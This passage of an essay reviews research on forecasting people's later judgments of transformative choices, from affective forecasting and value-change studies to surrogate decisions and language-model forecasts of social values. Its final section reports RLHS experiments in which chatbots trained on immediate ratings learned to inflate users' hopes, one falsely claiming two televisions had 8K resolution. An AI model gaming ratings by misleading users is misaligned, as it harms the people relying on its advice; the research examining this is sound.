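One worry is that people could justify anything this way. Chang cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy's kneecaps by deciding to do it. Chang replies that this power has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a commitment can supply a reason only when a person's other reasons leave the choice open, and the Mafioso has very good reasons not to shoot.

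That answers the Mafioso case, but it is still unclear whether the pianist has gained a reason or only a stronger preference, since she would feel and act much the same either way. If she gained only a preference, her later approval of the piano is a case of values adjusting to a choice.

If Chang is right, there is no fact about which career the young woman has most reason to choose before she commits herself to one. There may well be a fact about which one she will commit herself to, since nothing in Chang's account requires commitments to be uncaused. A perfect predictor could then tell her that she will choose the piano and be glad, but not that the piano is better for her. If her parents believed the forecast and enrolled her at a conservatoire without asking her, they could not justify this by citing a reason she had not yet created.

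She may not even have a present preference yet. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) considers whether people facing transformative choices have any preferences to begin with. Some people may construct a preference only while they deliberate, so Hein's coin would reveal nothing until they had thought for a while. It would then be hard to learn what someone wants by asking her early, but the way she constructs her preference could still be predictable.

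### When many people take the same path

People who commit themselves or aspire often reach similar outcomes. *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, includes the objection that vast numbers of people make similar large choices, so others should be able to learn from them. In her first paper, Ullmann-Margalit thought people could hardly draw on others' experience because big decisions are so rare and individual. By 2006, she had added a footnote observing that marriage is rare in one life but common in a society, and that institutions could use incentives to steer law graduates towards legal aid instead of corporate work. This would work only if the graduates' responses were somewhat predictable.

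Predicting a crowd is easier than predicting one person, though. Suppose everyone who takes a course like Bill's has a 70% chance of coming to love music, independently of the others. Of 10,000 such people, between 6,900 and 7,100 will very probably succeed. A concert hall could plan its seating from that forecast, while Bill would know only that his own chance was 70%. Better data might help him. If 95% of those who listen every night succeed, and Bill listens every night, the forecast for him is nearly as good as the forecast for the crowd.

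The objection works well against the claim that nobody can foresee values that people choose or grow into. It does much less to show that a forecast could replace the choosing or the growing. Nearly every child who goes to school will learn that seven times eight is fifty-six, but each of them still has to learn it. Similarly, the 70% figure describes people who listened, so it would no longer apply if the college cancelled the classes because it already knew the outcome.

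## How well people forecast their own reactions and values

Ruth might be bad at foreseeing how she would respond to life abroad, even if a perfect predictor could foresee it. Psychologists have tested how well people forecast how they will feel, such as how happy Ruth would be after a year in the new country, and what they will care about, such as how much it would then matter to her to live near her old friends. She could be right about one and wrong about the other. Neither is quite the same as her later judgment of whether going was a good choice.

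### Forecasting feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings "affective forecasting". Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, describe how a typical study works. Researchers first ask everyone how happy they are, often on a scale from 1 to 9. Before an event, such as a football game or the result of a medical test, people in one group predict how happy they will be afterwards. After the event, people in another group report how happy they are. The error is the gap between the average prediction and the average report. In other studies, the same people make predictions and later report their happiness.

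People are usually right about whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they exaggerate how strongly they will feel and for how long. This is known as impact bias. For example, people two months after a break-up and professors five years after being denied tenure were less unhappy than people in their position had predicted (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005).

People mispredict their reactions to an event partly because they forget how much else will be going on. Someone imagining their first year abroad, for example, would probably picture the farewell at the airport and not the many evenings watching television. In one study, college football fans overestimated how much they would think about the result of a game. Fans who first wrote out how they would spend the days after the game made more moderate predictions. People also underestimate how quickly they will adjust.

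### How the question is worded

Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the bias in people's forecasts comes from how researchers word their questions. Researchers ask a student to imagine that her candidate has won an election and to predict how happy she will be "in general". She may reasonably take this to mean happy about the election. After the election, they ask how happy she is in general without mentioning the election, and she answers about her life.

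Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in 2008. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be, from 1 to 9, a few days after an Obama victory. Half predicted their happiness in general and half predicted their happiness about the result, but the two halves gave almost identical answers. Obama's supporters predicted 7.4 in general and 7.5 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.0 and 3.1.

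After Obama won, students asked how happy they were in general gave much more moderate answers than they had predicted, while those asked how happy they were about the result gave answers close to their predictions. In the second group, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. In a second study, 99 students answered the general question about a future election and then explained how they had understood it. Depending on how the researchers phrased the options, 75% or 81% thought it was about the election.

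In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that Levine and colleagues' review of earlier studies left out many contrary results, miscoded some studies and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the recommended corrections. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. Levine and colleagues dispute only how much of the measured error is real.

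A later judgment is about a particular choice, so the question about the event is more relevant to forecasting it than the question about general happiness. In the election study, students' predicted and reported happiness about the result had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.30 for happiness in general. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The 0.89 covers supporters of both candidates, so anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have predicted much of that student's reaction. The students' political values were also the same after three weeks, as far as anyone knows.

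People can still misjudge their feelings about a specific event. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 adults to choose an event in their lives four weeks away, such as signing for a new home or giving relatives bad medical news, and predict how they would feel about it. When the researchers phoned within eight hours of the event, people on average felt better about it than they had predicted, especially if it was unpleasant. But their predictions were informative, since people who had expected to feel better than others usually did.

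### Ordinary and transformative events

Elections and exams rarely change what a person cares about. Mathony and Messerli asked whether people forecast less accurately when an event is transformative. We would expect this if Paul is right that people can't imagine such an event well enough to value it.

The analysis started with the 84 studies in Levine and colleagues' review. It counted an event as transformative if the event met both parts of Paul's definition, as a serious disease might. Ordinary events, such as a football game, met neither. It excluded studies that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness, and studies whose results did not fit clearly into either group. This left 44 studies of ordinary events (4,104 people) and four of transformative events (926 people).

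Mathony and Messerli measured the error in each study with Hedges's *g*, which is the gap between the average prediction and the average report, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a *g* of 0.7 means that the average prediction was off by about one point. The researchers averaged the errors, giving larger studies more weight, and got 0.697 for ordinary events and 0.706 for transformative ones.

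Chance could easily produce a difference this small (*p* = 0.49). But failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference big enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they found that psychologists treat as clinically relevant, and the test ruled out anything larger. They conclude that being transformative is not what makes an experience hard to imagine, and that Paul's main argument is therefore mistaken if happiness forecasts are a fair test of it.

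The equivalence test provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because it treats the 926 people as the sample. The number of different experiences matters more for generalising about transformative experiences, and there were at most a handful. Data from hundreds of patients can show very precisely how wrong people are about one disease without revealing much about parenthood or emigration. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the errors in the four studies were 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. They average 0.7, but if we treat the four events as a sample of all transformative events, the usual 95% range for the true average runs from about 0 to 1.4. That range is too wide to show that transformative and ordinary events differ by less than 0.24.

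Mathony and Messerli also ignored the direction of each study's error, so that overestimates in one study would not cancel underestimates in another. This makes sense for measuring the size of errors, but it could hide a difference between ordinary and transformative events. If people overestimated their reactions to ordinary events by 0.7 and underestimated their reactions to transformative ones by 0.7, the two averages would be equal.

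Errors within a single study can still cancel out. Suppose ten people who are about to become parents all predict a happiness of 7, and five end up at 9 and five at 5. Everyone was wrong by two points, but the average prediction equals the average report, so *g* is zero. This matters for Paul's argument because her prospective parent wants to know whether she herself will be among the happier parents.

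Measuring happiness in general brings back Levine and colleagues' problem with wording. Mathony and Messerli reply that they are only comparing two kinds of event, so it doesn't matter whether impact bias is real. Their reply works if the wording inflates both errors equally, but it may not. A serious illness probably comes to mind much more often than last month's football game, so a patient's happiness in general may be close to her happiness about the illness. If misreading the question added 0.4 to the error for ordinary events and only 0.1 for transformative ones, the remaining errors would be about 0.3 and 0.6, so the error for transformative events would be twice as large.

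Mathony and Messerli admit that they cannot tell whether people based their forecasts on imagining the event or on what others had told them. This leaves a gap in their case against Paul, whose claim is about imagination. It matters less for judging how well people predict their reactions, since a forecast based on a friend's advice is just as useful.

The result still counts somewhat against the idea that people's forecasts of happiness get far worse when an event is transformative. Christophe and Hansenne also cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Coteț and David, which found that familiarity with an event made no difference to accuracy. Mathony and Messerli's poster suggests that this may be because people remember familiar experiences inaccurately too. If so, Paul may be overestimating how well people can imagine ordinary outcomes. But an error of 0.7 is moderately large by psychologists' usual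 standards, so it is more accurate to say that people are equally bad at both kinds of forecast than that they are equally good.

### Illness and disability

Studies of illness give examples of these errors. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review written partly for charity donors, describes one study of people on dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail, and another of people with chronic conditions such as diabetes and epilepsy.

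| Condition | Scale | Healthy people's own rating | Healthy people's prediction for life with the condition | Patients' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | −2 to +2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chronic illness | 1 to 9 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

In both studies, healthy people thought the illness would make people much less happy, but the patients reported being nearly as happy as healthy people. The predictions and the ratings came from different people, so the studies don't show how wrong any individual would have been about their own illness. The pattern also doesn't hold for every condition. Some disabilities lower well-being for a long time, and people adapt less to depression than to paraplegia, although most people expect the opposite.

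Patients can also mispredict recovery. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year after the operation, but it rose by 15. Afterwards, they also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time. A patient who says the operation changed her life may therefore be comparing her present life with a past that was not as bad as she remembers. Similar memory errors could affect anyone who compares a new life with an old one.

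The dialysis patients expected to rate their mood at 1.2 if they were healthy, higher than the 0.8 that healthy people reported. So they presumably still wanted to be well, although they were about as happy as healthy people. Their happiness would be a poor guide to whether they would choose dialysis over health, and it doesn't show whether their values had changed. A patient who used to care most about mountain climbing might be happy because she has found a way to keep climbing, or because she no longer cares about it.

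### Forecasting values

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested directly whether people foresee changes in their values. They asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and pleasure. Half then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years in the future. The researchers compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories covered the same decade of life.

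At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but remained in those over 50. Similar studies of personality and of preferences, such as favourite music and food, had the same result. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people recognise how much they have changed but believe they have more or less finished changing. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

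Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow the same people for ten years, which is a weakness of their study. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the older group may have exaggerated how much it had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a survey that had measured 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. The change people remembered was close to the change in that survey, and the change they predicted was smaller. The researchers had no similar check for values.

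Another objection is that predicting no change can be the best guess for someone who fully expects to change. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 out of 9, and thinks she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5. Researchers would record her as expecting no change, even though she is certain that her rating will move by two points. The writer David Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about preferences. If someone has a 30% chance of changing each of five favourites, she should predict that each one will stay the same. But if the chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will change.

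One way around this is to ask people how much they will change without asking how. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports a study that did this for values. About 80 British participants rated the change in their values at 5.1 for the past ten years but only 3.8 for the next ten, so not knowing the direction of the change can't be the whole explanation.

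But when Chinese participants in the same study rated their values one by one, there was no clear gap between the change they remembered (1.18) and the change they expected (1.10). British participants expected almost the same amount of change (1.09) but remembered more (1.61). Perhaps the British really had changed more, or perhaps they exaggerated their past change. A gap between remembered and expected change therefore does not by itself show that the prediction is wrong.

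*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) provides a better test because it followed the same people over time. In the first study, 155 students rated their values and personality, predicted their ratings a year later, and rated themselves again when the year was up. A second study followed 203 students for four months around their graduation. On average, people changed more than they had predicted, and this was true of values in both studies. They also expected more improvement than they got, mostly because few of them expected to get worse in any way.

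Some of the extra change is probably noise, because people answer the same questionnaire a little differently from week to week even when they have not changed. This adds to the change that researchers measure but not to the change that people predict, because people make their predictions in the same sitting as their first ratings. Only a ten-item personality questionnaire did not fit the general pattern. People's answers to it were much steadier over two weeks than their answers to the five-item version, as we would expect if unsteady answers explain part of the result.

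The finding about improvement is also hard to apply to values. Molouki and colleagues counted it as an improvement when a value became more important to someone, because most people in a separate survey said they would welcome that. But if Ruth came to care two points less about security and two points more about adventure, the changes would cancel out, and she would count as neither improving nor declining. This kind of replacement matters most for a transformative choice.

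None of these studies selected people who were about to emigrate or have a child. Anat Bardi's research suggests that emigrants' values shift, but whether they expected this is a separate question. The students who graduated were at least going through a major life change, but four months is a short time, and most students have expected to graduate for years.

### Rating a whole life

Researchers have also studied how well people predict their overall rating of their lives, which is closer to a judgment than a mood is. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. They rated their lives again about nine years later. About 38% had predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little. Younger and middle-aged people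 tended to expect too much improvement, and older people too much decline.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) analysed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and concluded the opposite, that people underestimate how much their satisfaction will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, showed that the answer depends on whether the direction of change counts. If it doesn't, people underestimated the change, predicting an average of 0.82 points when their ratings moved by 0.97. If it does, their predictions were 0.26 points too optimistic. Someone who rates her life at 7, predicts 8 and ends up at 5 has both underestimated the size of the change and been too optimistic.

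The survey also shows that people's current life satisfaction predicted their satisfaction nine years later better than their own forecasts did. Their later ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings they gave their lives when they made the forecasts, but only 0.36 with the forecasts themselves.

These are ratings of life overall, not forecasts of values, and they are not quite forecasts of feelings either, since a person can rate her life highly in a bad week. They also reflect everything that happened to her in nine years, so they don't show how she judges any one choice. The studies of elections, personal events and illness measured feelings, and only the end of history research and Molouki and colleagues' work examined values. To test the later judgment directly, researchers would ask people before a first child or a move abroad what they expected to value and whether they expected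 to be glad of the choice, then ask them years later what they valued and whether they were glad.

None of the studies described here did this. Crockett (2026), in an encyclopedia entry on transformative experience, notes that researchers can rarely produce such experiences on demand. Psychedelic drugs are an exception, and experimenters have recorded lasting changes in people who took them in a laboratory. For most others, researchers would have to find people who were already about to have the experience and record their predictions beforehand.

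## How well outsiders and machines forecast another person's judgment

People often misjudge how they will react to an event and how much their values will change, and someone else might predict both more accurately. An outsider can look at how things turned out for other people without having to imagine the new life, and a computer program can do this for thousands of people. Researchers have tested strangers, relatives and machine-learning models as forecasters. Most of these tests were about feelings, present choices or circumstances, so they offer only indirect evidence about how well anyone can predict a person's later judgment of a big decision.

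### A stranger's report

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009), female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some first saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, hometown and favourite film, while the others saw only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another student had given her own date with him. In this small test (25 women), those who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and they were also more accurate when they knew only how another student had reacted. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy from asking a stranger at 30 to 60%.

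The participants and independent judges expected the opposite. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, Korean participants showed the same reluctance to use other people's reports. People also expected a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, but it wasn't.

Gilbert goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), saying that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. The experiments don't fully support this, because a photograph and a list of favourites are very little information from which to imagine an event, and the students were similar people reacting to the same short event.

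A single report is useful only when people react alike. Suppose each woman's rating of a man depends on his general appeal and her own taste, and that taste typically moves a rating by 10 points. Two women's ratings of the same man will typically differ by about 14 points, so one woman's report predicts another's rating better than her own imagination does only if her imagined rating would be off by more than 14 points. People disagree much more about parenthood. If 60% of parents value it at 9 and 40% at 1, as in the earlier example, two parents picked at random will disagree 48% of the time. Asking one parent would be little better than tossing a coin, though asking a few hundred would give a good estimate of the odds.

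People can also improve their own forecasts. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research in which people made more accurate predictions about illness after exercises that drew their attention to how people adapt.

### Relatives who speak for a patient

When a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, doctors usually ask a relative or friend, known as a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. The patient can't confirm the answer, so researchers test surrogates with hypothetical cases. They ask a patient whether she would want, say, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, a figure cited in *Prediction of life-story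 narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, surrogates predicted which stroke treatments patients would accept and were right 76.5% of the time. On the easiest question, whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" for everyone would have been right more often than the surrogates.

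The study also reports kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Since 97.5% of the surrogates also answered "yes" to the drug question, surrogates and patients would have agreed about 95.1% of the time if the researchers had paired them at random. The real pairs agreed 0.9 percentage points more often, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of 0.18. On whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, about chance level.

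The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which covers studies with a median accuracy of 71%, includes one from 1994 in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such talks may mainly reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know. The talks may also make surrogates overconfident. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people said that earlier conversations made them confident they were deciding rightly, but they couldn't entirely set aside their own wishes.

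These studies compare the surrogate's prediction with what patients say now about conditions they have usually never had, so even a surrogate who predicts perfectly might be a poor guide to a patient's later judgment. Healthy people tend to underestimate how happy they would be on dialysis, so a wife could correctly predict that her husband would refuse it, even though he might have been glad of it had he accepted.

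### Predicting lives from thousands of facts

A computer can use far more information about a person than a relative can keep in mind. The Fragile Families Challenge, published by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, tested how much this helps. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data from a study of more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The organisers withheld the outcomes for some families and used them to score the predictions.

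Nobody predicted any of the outcomes well. Forecasts were scored by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than guessing the average would give. A simple model with just four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

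The teams tried to predict outcomes such as grades and evictions rather than judgments, but a woman's later view of having a child probably depends partly on similar events, such as whether she loses her job when the child is small. If 13,000 variables can't predict such an event, they are unlikely to predict the part of her judgment that depends on it. Newer methods may do better than those the teams used.

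### An algorithm that reads the patient's emails

Some medical ethicists want an algorithm to help surrogates. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) describes two versions of the idea. The older one is the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It uses the choices of people with a similar background and medical condition to estimate what a patient would choose. If 80% of similar patients would refuse a ventilator, it predicts that the patient would too.

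This goes wrong for the other 20%. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or 4P, which would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts. A woman who had often written that she wanted doctors to try everything might then get a different prediction than most patients like her.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the general idea of a patient preference predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. The surrogates also wanted to control how doctors used the predictions, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

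Earp and colleagues argued that the 4P was technically feasible, but that does not show it is accurate. A good test would compare its predictions with those of the patient's spouse and with the simple guess that she wants what most patients want, which the stroke study suggests can be hard to beat. To show anything about later judgments, the researchers would also have to follow patients who recovered and ask whether they were glad they had been treated.

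Villiger cites a more ambitious proposal to use the 4P to help patients who can decide for themselves but are unsure, and another to help justify overruling a patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments. Even if the 4P could identify those commitments reliably, someone would still have to argue that they should outweigh what she says she wants.

### Other people's values or one's own

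Villiger argues that no tool of this kind can predict how much a person would value a transformative outcome. A 4P given a woman's diary and a count of the baby videos she watches could not predict how she would value parenthood without a general rule, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more.

If the rule comes from other people's lives, Villiger says, the 4P has only used her data to put her in a narrower reference class, and the values it predicts are really those other people's. The rule could instead come from her own past, for example if she has always been happiest with the options she wrote about most warmly. The prediction would then rest on her own values, but only about things like jobs and holidays, because she has never been a parent. Villiger calls this a dilemma and asks what the woman should do if the two kinds of prediction disagree.

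He also points out that different people's utilities share no common scale, a problem that Ruth's ratings before and after her move also raised. To convert other parents' utilities into the woman's, the 4P would need at least two outcomes whose values it could match between them and her, and Villiger thinks there are none. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, the steps between them may not be equal, and an outcome's value depends on more than how much someone likes it.

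Predicting her preference directly from other people's choices would avoid using utilities. Villiger rejects this too, because if people choose parenthood without knowing its value, their choices don't reveal that value.

The dilemma is a good argument against calling the predicted values her own, but it doesn't show that the prediction would be wrong. Every forecast about something a person has never done relies on a rule drawn from other cases. A surgeon who tells a patient how he will probably feel a month after his first heart operation relies on other patients' recoveries, and this is no reason to think the surgeon is mistaken.

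A forecaster can also combine both kinds of evidence. Suppose researchers collected diaries that 1,000 people had written before having children, and found that 80% of those who wrote warmly about children were later glad to be parents, compared with 50% of the rest. The woman's diary would be evidence about her, and the other parents' outcomes would show what such a diary predicts. Her writing could be correlated with a value that she can't know in advance. Villiger asks why warm writing should predict such a value, but researchers could check whether it does. If the diary and the reference class supported different forecasts, researchers could check which had been more accurate for earlier parents in the same position.

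The lack of a common utility scale is also a smaller obstacle to forecasting her later judgment than to calculating an expected utility from that forecast. People can say whether they would make the same choice again, and a forecast that 80% of people like her would say yes doesn't require anyone to convert utilities. She does need a common scale to weigh a small chance of misery against a large chance of contentment, because she has to know how bad the misery would be.

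Villiger partly anticipates this reply. He points out that even if the predictions were accurate, the woman would still see the parent she would become as a stranger. She might get to know that parent by talking to a "digital twin", a language model that imitates her as she would be after having a child. Villiger doubts this would work better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. He adds that no prediction can settle how much weight to give her future values.

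He seems right about all of this, but his conclusion that AI cannot predict what a transformative outcome would be worth to someone also assumes that the necessary data don't exist. For parenthood, researchers could collect much of the data by questioning people before and after they had children. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge give a better reason than the dilemma does to doubt that these data would make individual predictions accurate.

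### Predicting which research experts will prefer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an interest in whether AI can predict expert judgments because it may want AI to take over some AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had scored one at least two points above the other and reported strong confidence.

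Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected by chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for the best model's score is about 10 points, so even that score is barely distinguishable from chance.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a research question, and Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it did so. The models focused on that anyway when the two proposals answered the same question. Their accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 points when they couldn't see the question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering.

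The experts were hard to predict partly because they often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for their first look at 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A forecast of a hasty judgment can't be very accurate if the same person might have judged differently on another day.

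Discussion changed some of the experts' scores in *TASTE*, but nothing in the study was likely to change what they cared about in research. The models therefore had to predict only how the experts would apply their existing standards. To forecast the ministers' approval of a plan that would transform their lives, an AI system would also have to predict what their standards would be in ten years.

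### Forecasting a whole society's values

Changes in values may be easier to predict for a whole society, where individual quirks average out. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) suggests that AI developers should consider where human values are heading, and tests whether language models can forecast this. Ghenis gave an older OpenAI model the results up to 2010 for 16 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, and asked it to predict the results for 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast that repeated the 2010 figures.

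The model usually predicted the right direction of change but underestimated the largest shifts. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%. Its training data also included text written as late as September 2021, which may have already reflected much of the change it was supposed to predict.

Ghenis ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%, 14 points below the prediction. Repeating the 2021 figure would have been wrong by only 7 points.

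The survey had moved mostly online by then, so part of the fall may reflect how people answer on a screen rather than what they think, which makes the result less clear as evidence about values. But an AI system that forecasts approval would face the same difficulty, since people's answers would be the main evidence of whether they approved.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) report more impressive results in *Beyond Static Snapshots*. They divided people in China and the United States into groups, such as middle-aged American women with higher education and a medium income. Language models then predicted each group's most common answers in the latest round of the World Values Survey (2017 in the United States, 2018 in China). On questions that had appeared in earlier rounds, the best models scored about 80%, up from 54% and 60% before the researchers trained them on past answers and gave them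 each group's previous answer.

But this was not a real forecast, because the models received summaries of major events between the two surveys and their training data included text from after the later one. Pi and colleagues also didn't compare the models with a forecaster who repeated each group's answer from the earlier survey. If four in five answers stayed the same, that forecaster would have scored 80% without predicting any change.

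Language models have trouble reproducing even past changes in people's values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would have answered World Values Survey questions in particular years. The models described countries' latest values fairly well. But in the ten countries whose values had moved clearly in one direction, they reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement, depending on the model. Values had reversed direction in six other countries, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases (four models for each of six countries).

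This tested what the models knew about the past, not how well they forecast, but the result fits with GPT-4o's mistake about same-sex relations. A model that tends to continue a trend will do well in decades when the trend holds and badly when something breaks it, as a transformative plan for a whole country probably would.

### Forecasting what has never happened

Ghenis is most interested in what people would value if AI made everyone much richer. No survey can measure this yet, so he looks at people who are already well off. In 2024, 67% of the highest-income quarter of Americans saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the lowest-income quarter. If money caused the difference, making everybody rich might move the whole country towards 67%.

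Ghenis acknowledges that the difference may have other causes, such as education. Even if money is the cause, the difference may depend on having more of it than other people. A rise in everyone's income would not give everyone that advantage, so the views of today's rich might be a poor guide to what people would think in a country where everybody was rich.

An AI system forecasting the ministers' approval of its plan could also learn from its past mistakes. In Ghenis's tests, the ranges that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so only about 40% to 50% of the time. A system with a similar record could widen its ranges. But this would help only if the plan resembled the earlier cases, and a plan without precedent might produce much larger errors.

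Past data may also fit two explanations that lead to opposite predictions about something new. If members of communes were glad of their shared kitchens, the reason might have been that they had company or that they had chosen to live that way. Under the plan, the ministers would have company but no choice. A forecaster might predict that eight of the nine will be glad based on the first explanation, but only two based on the second.

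To test which explanation was right, the system would need data on people who lived with others without choosing to, perhaps in barracks or boarding schools. It would then have to estimate how similar those settings are to a small town with a shared kitchen.

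## AI systems that act on forecasts of approval

Even a forecaster with good data on barracks, boarding schools and communes would need to know whether to predict what the nine ministers would say today, after a month's thought, or after ten years in the new towns. AI researchers have built or proposed several systems that use predicted human verdicts to guide their actions. The designs differ in whose verdict the system predicts and when the person gives it.

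| Design | Who gives the verdict | When |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | People who rate the system's outputs | Soon after they see an output |
| Feedback after simulated consequences (RLHS) | Raters, human or simulated | After they see what followed in a simulation |
| Approval of each step by foresight (MONA) | The overseer | Without seeing what the step led to |
| Approval-directed agent | The overseer | After long thought, which the system only imagines |
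| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity, as it would be if people knew more | Never, because the verdict is hypothetical |

### Ratings given on the spot

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the better one, usually soon after reading them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

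Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given before the outcome is known is partly a prediction. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before her television arrives is rating the television she expects. Because the chatbot's answer shaped that expectation, training on her rating rewards the chatbot for raising her hopes. In the main experiments, a language model played both the shoppers and the raters. As training went on, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she wanted, when neither did.

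A reward model of this kind would predict how the new towns sound to someone who has just read about them. A proposal that dwelt on the shared meals and left out the lost careers would probably score better than a franker one. If the ministers rated a frank proposal, the reward model could correctly predict that seven of the nine would refuse. But it would still predict a refusal ten years later, when eight of them were glad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a learned reward model can lock in the values people had when they gave their ratings.

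### Ratings given after the consequences

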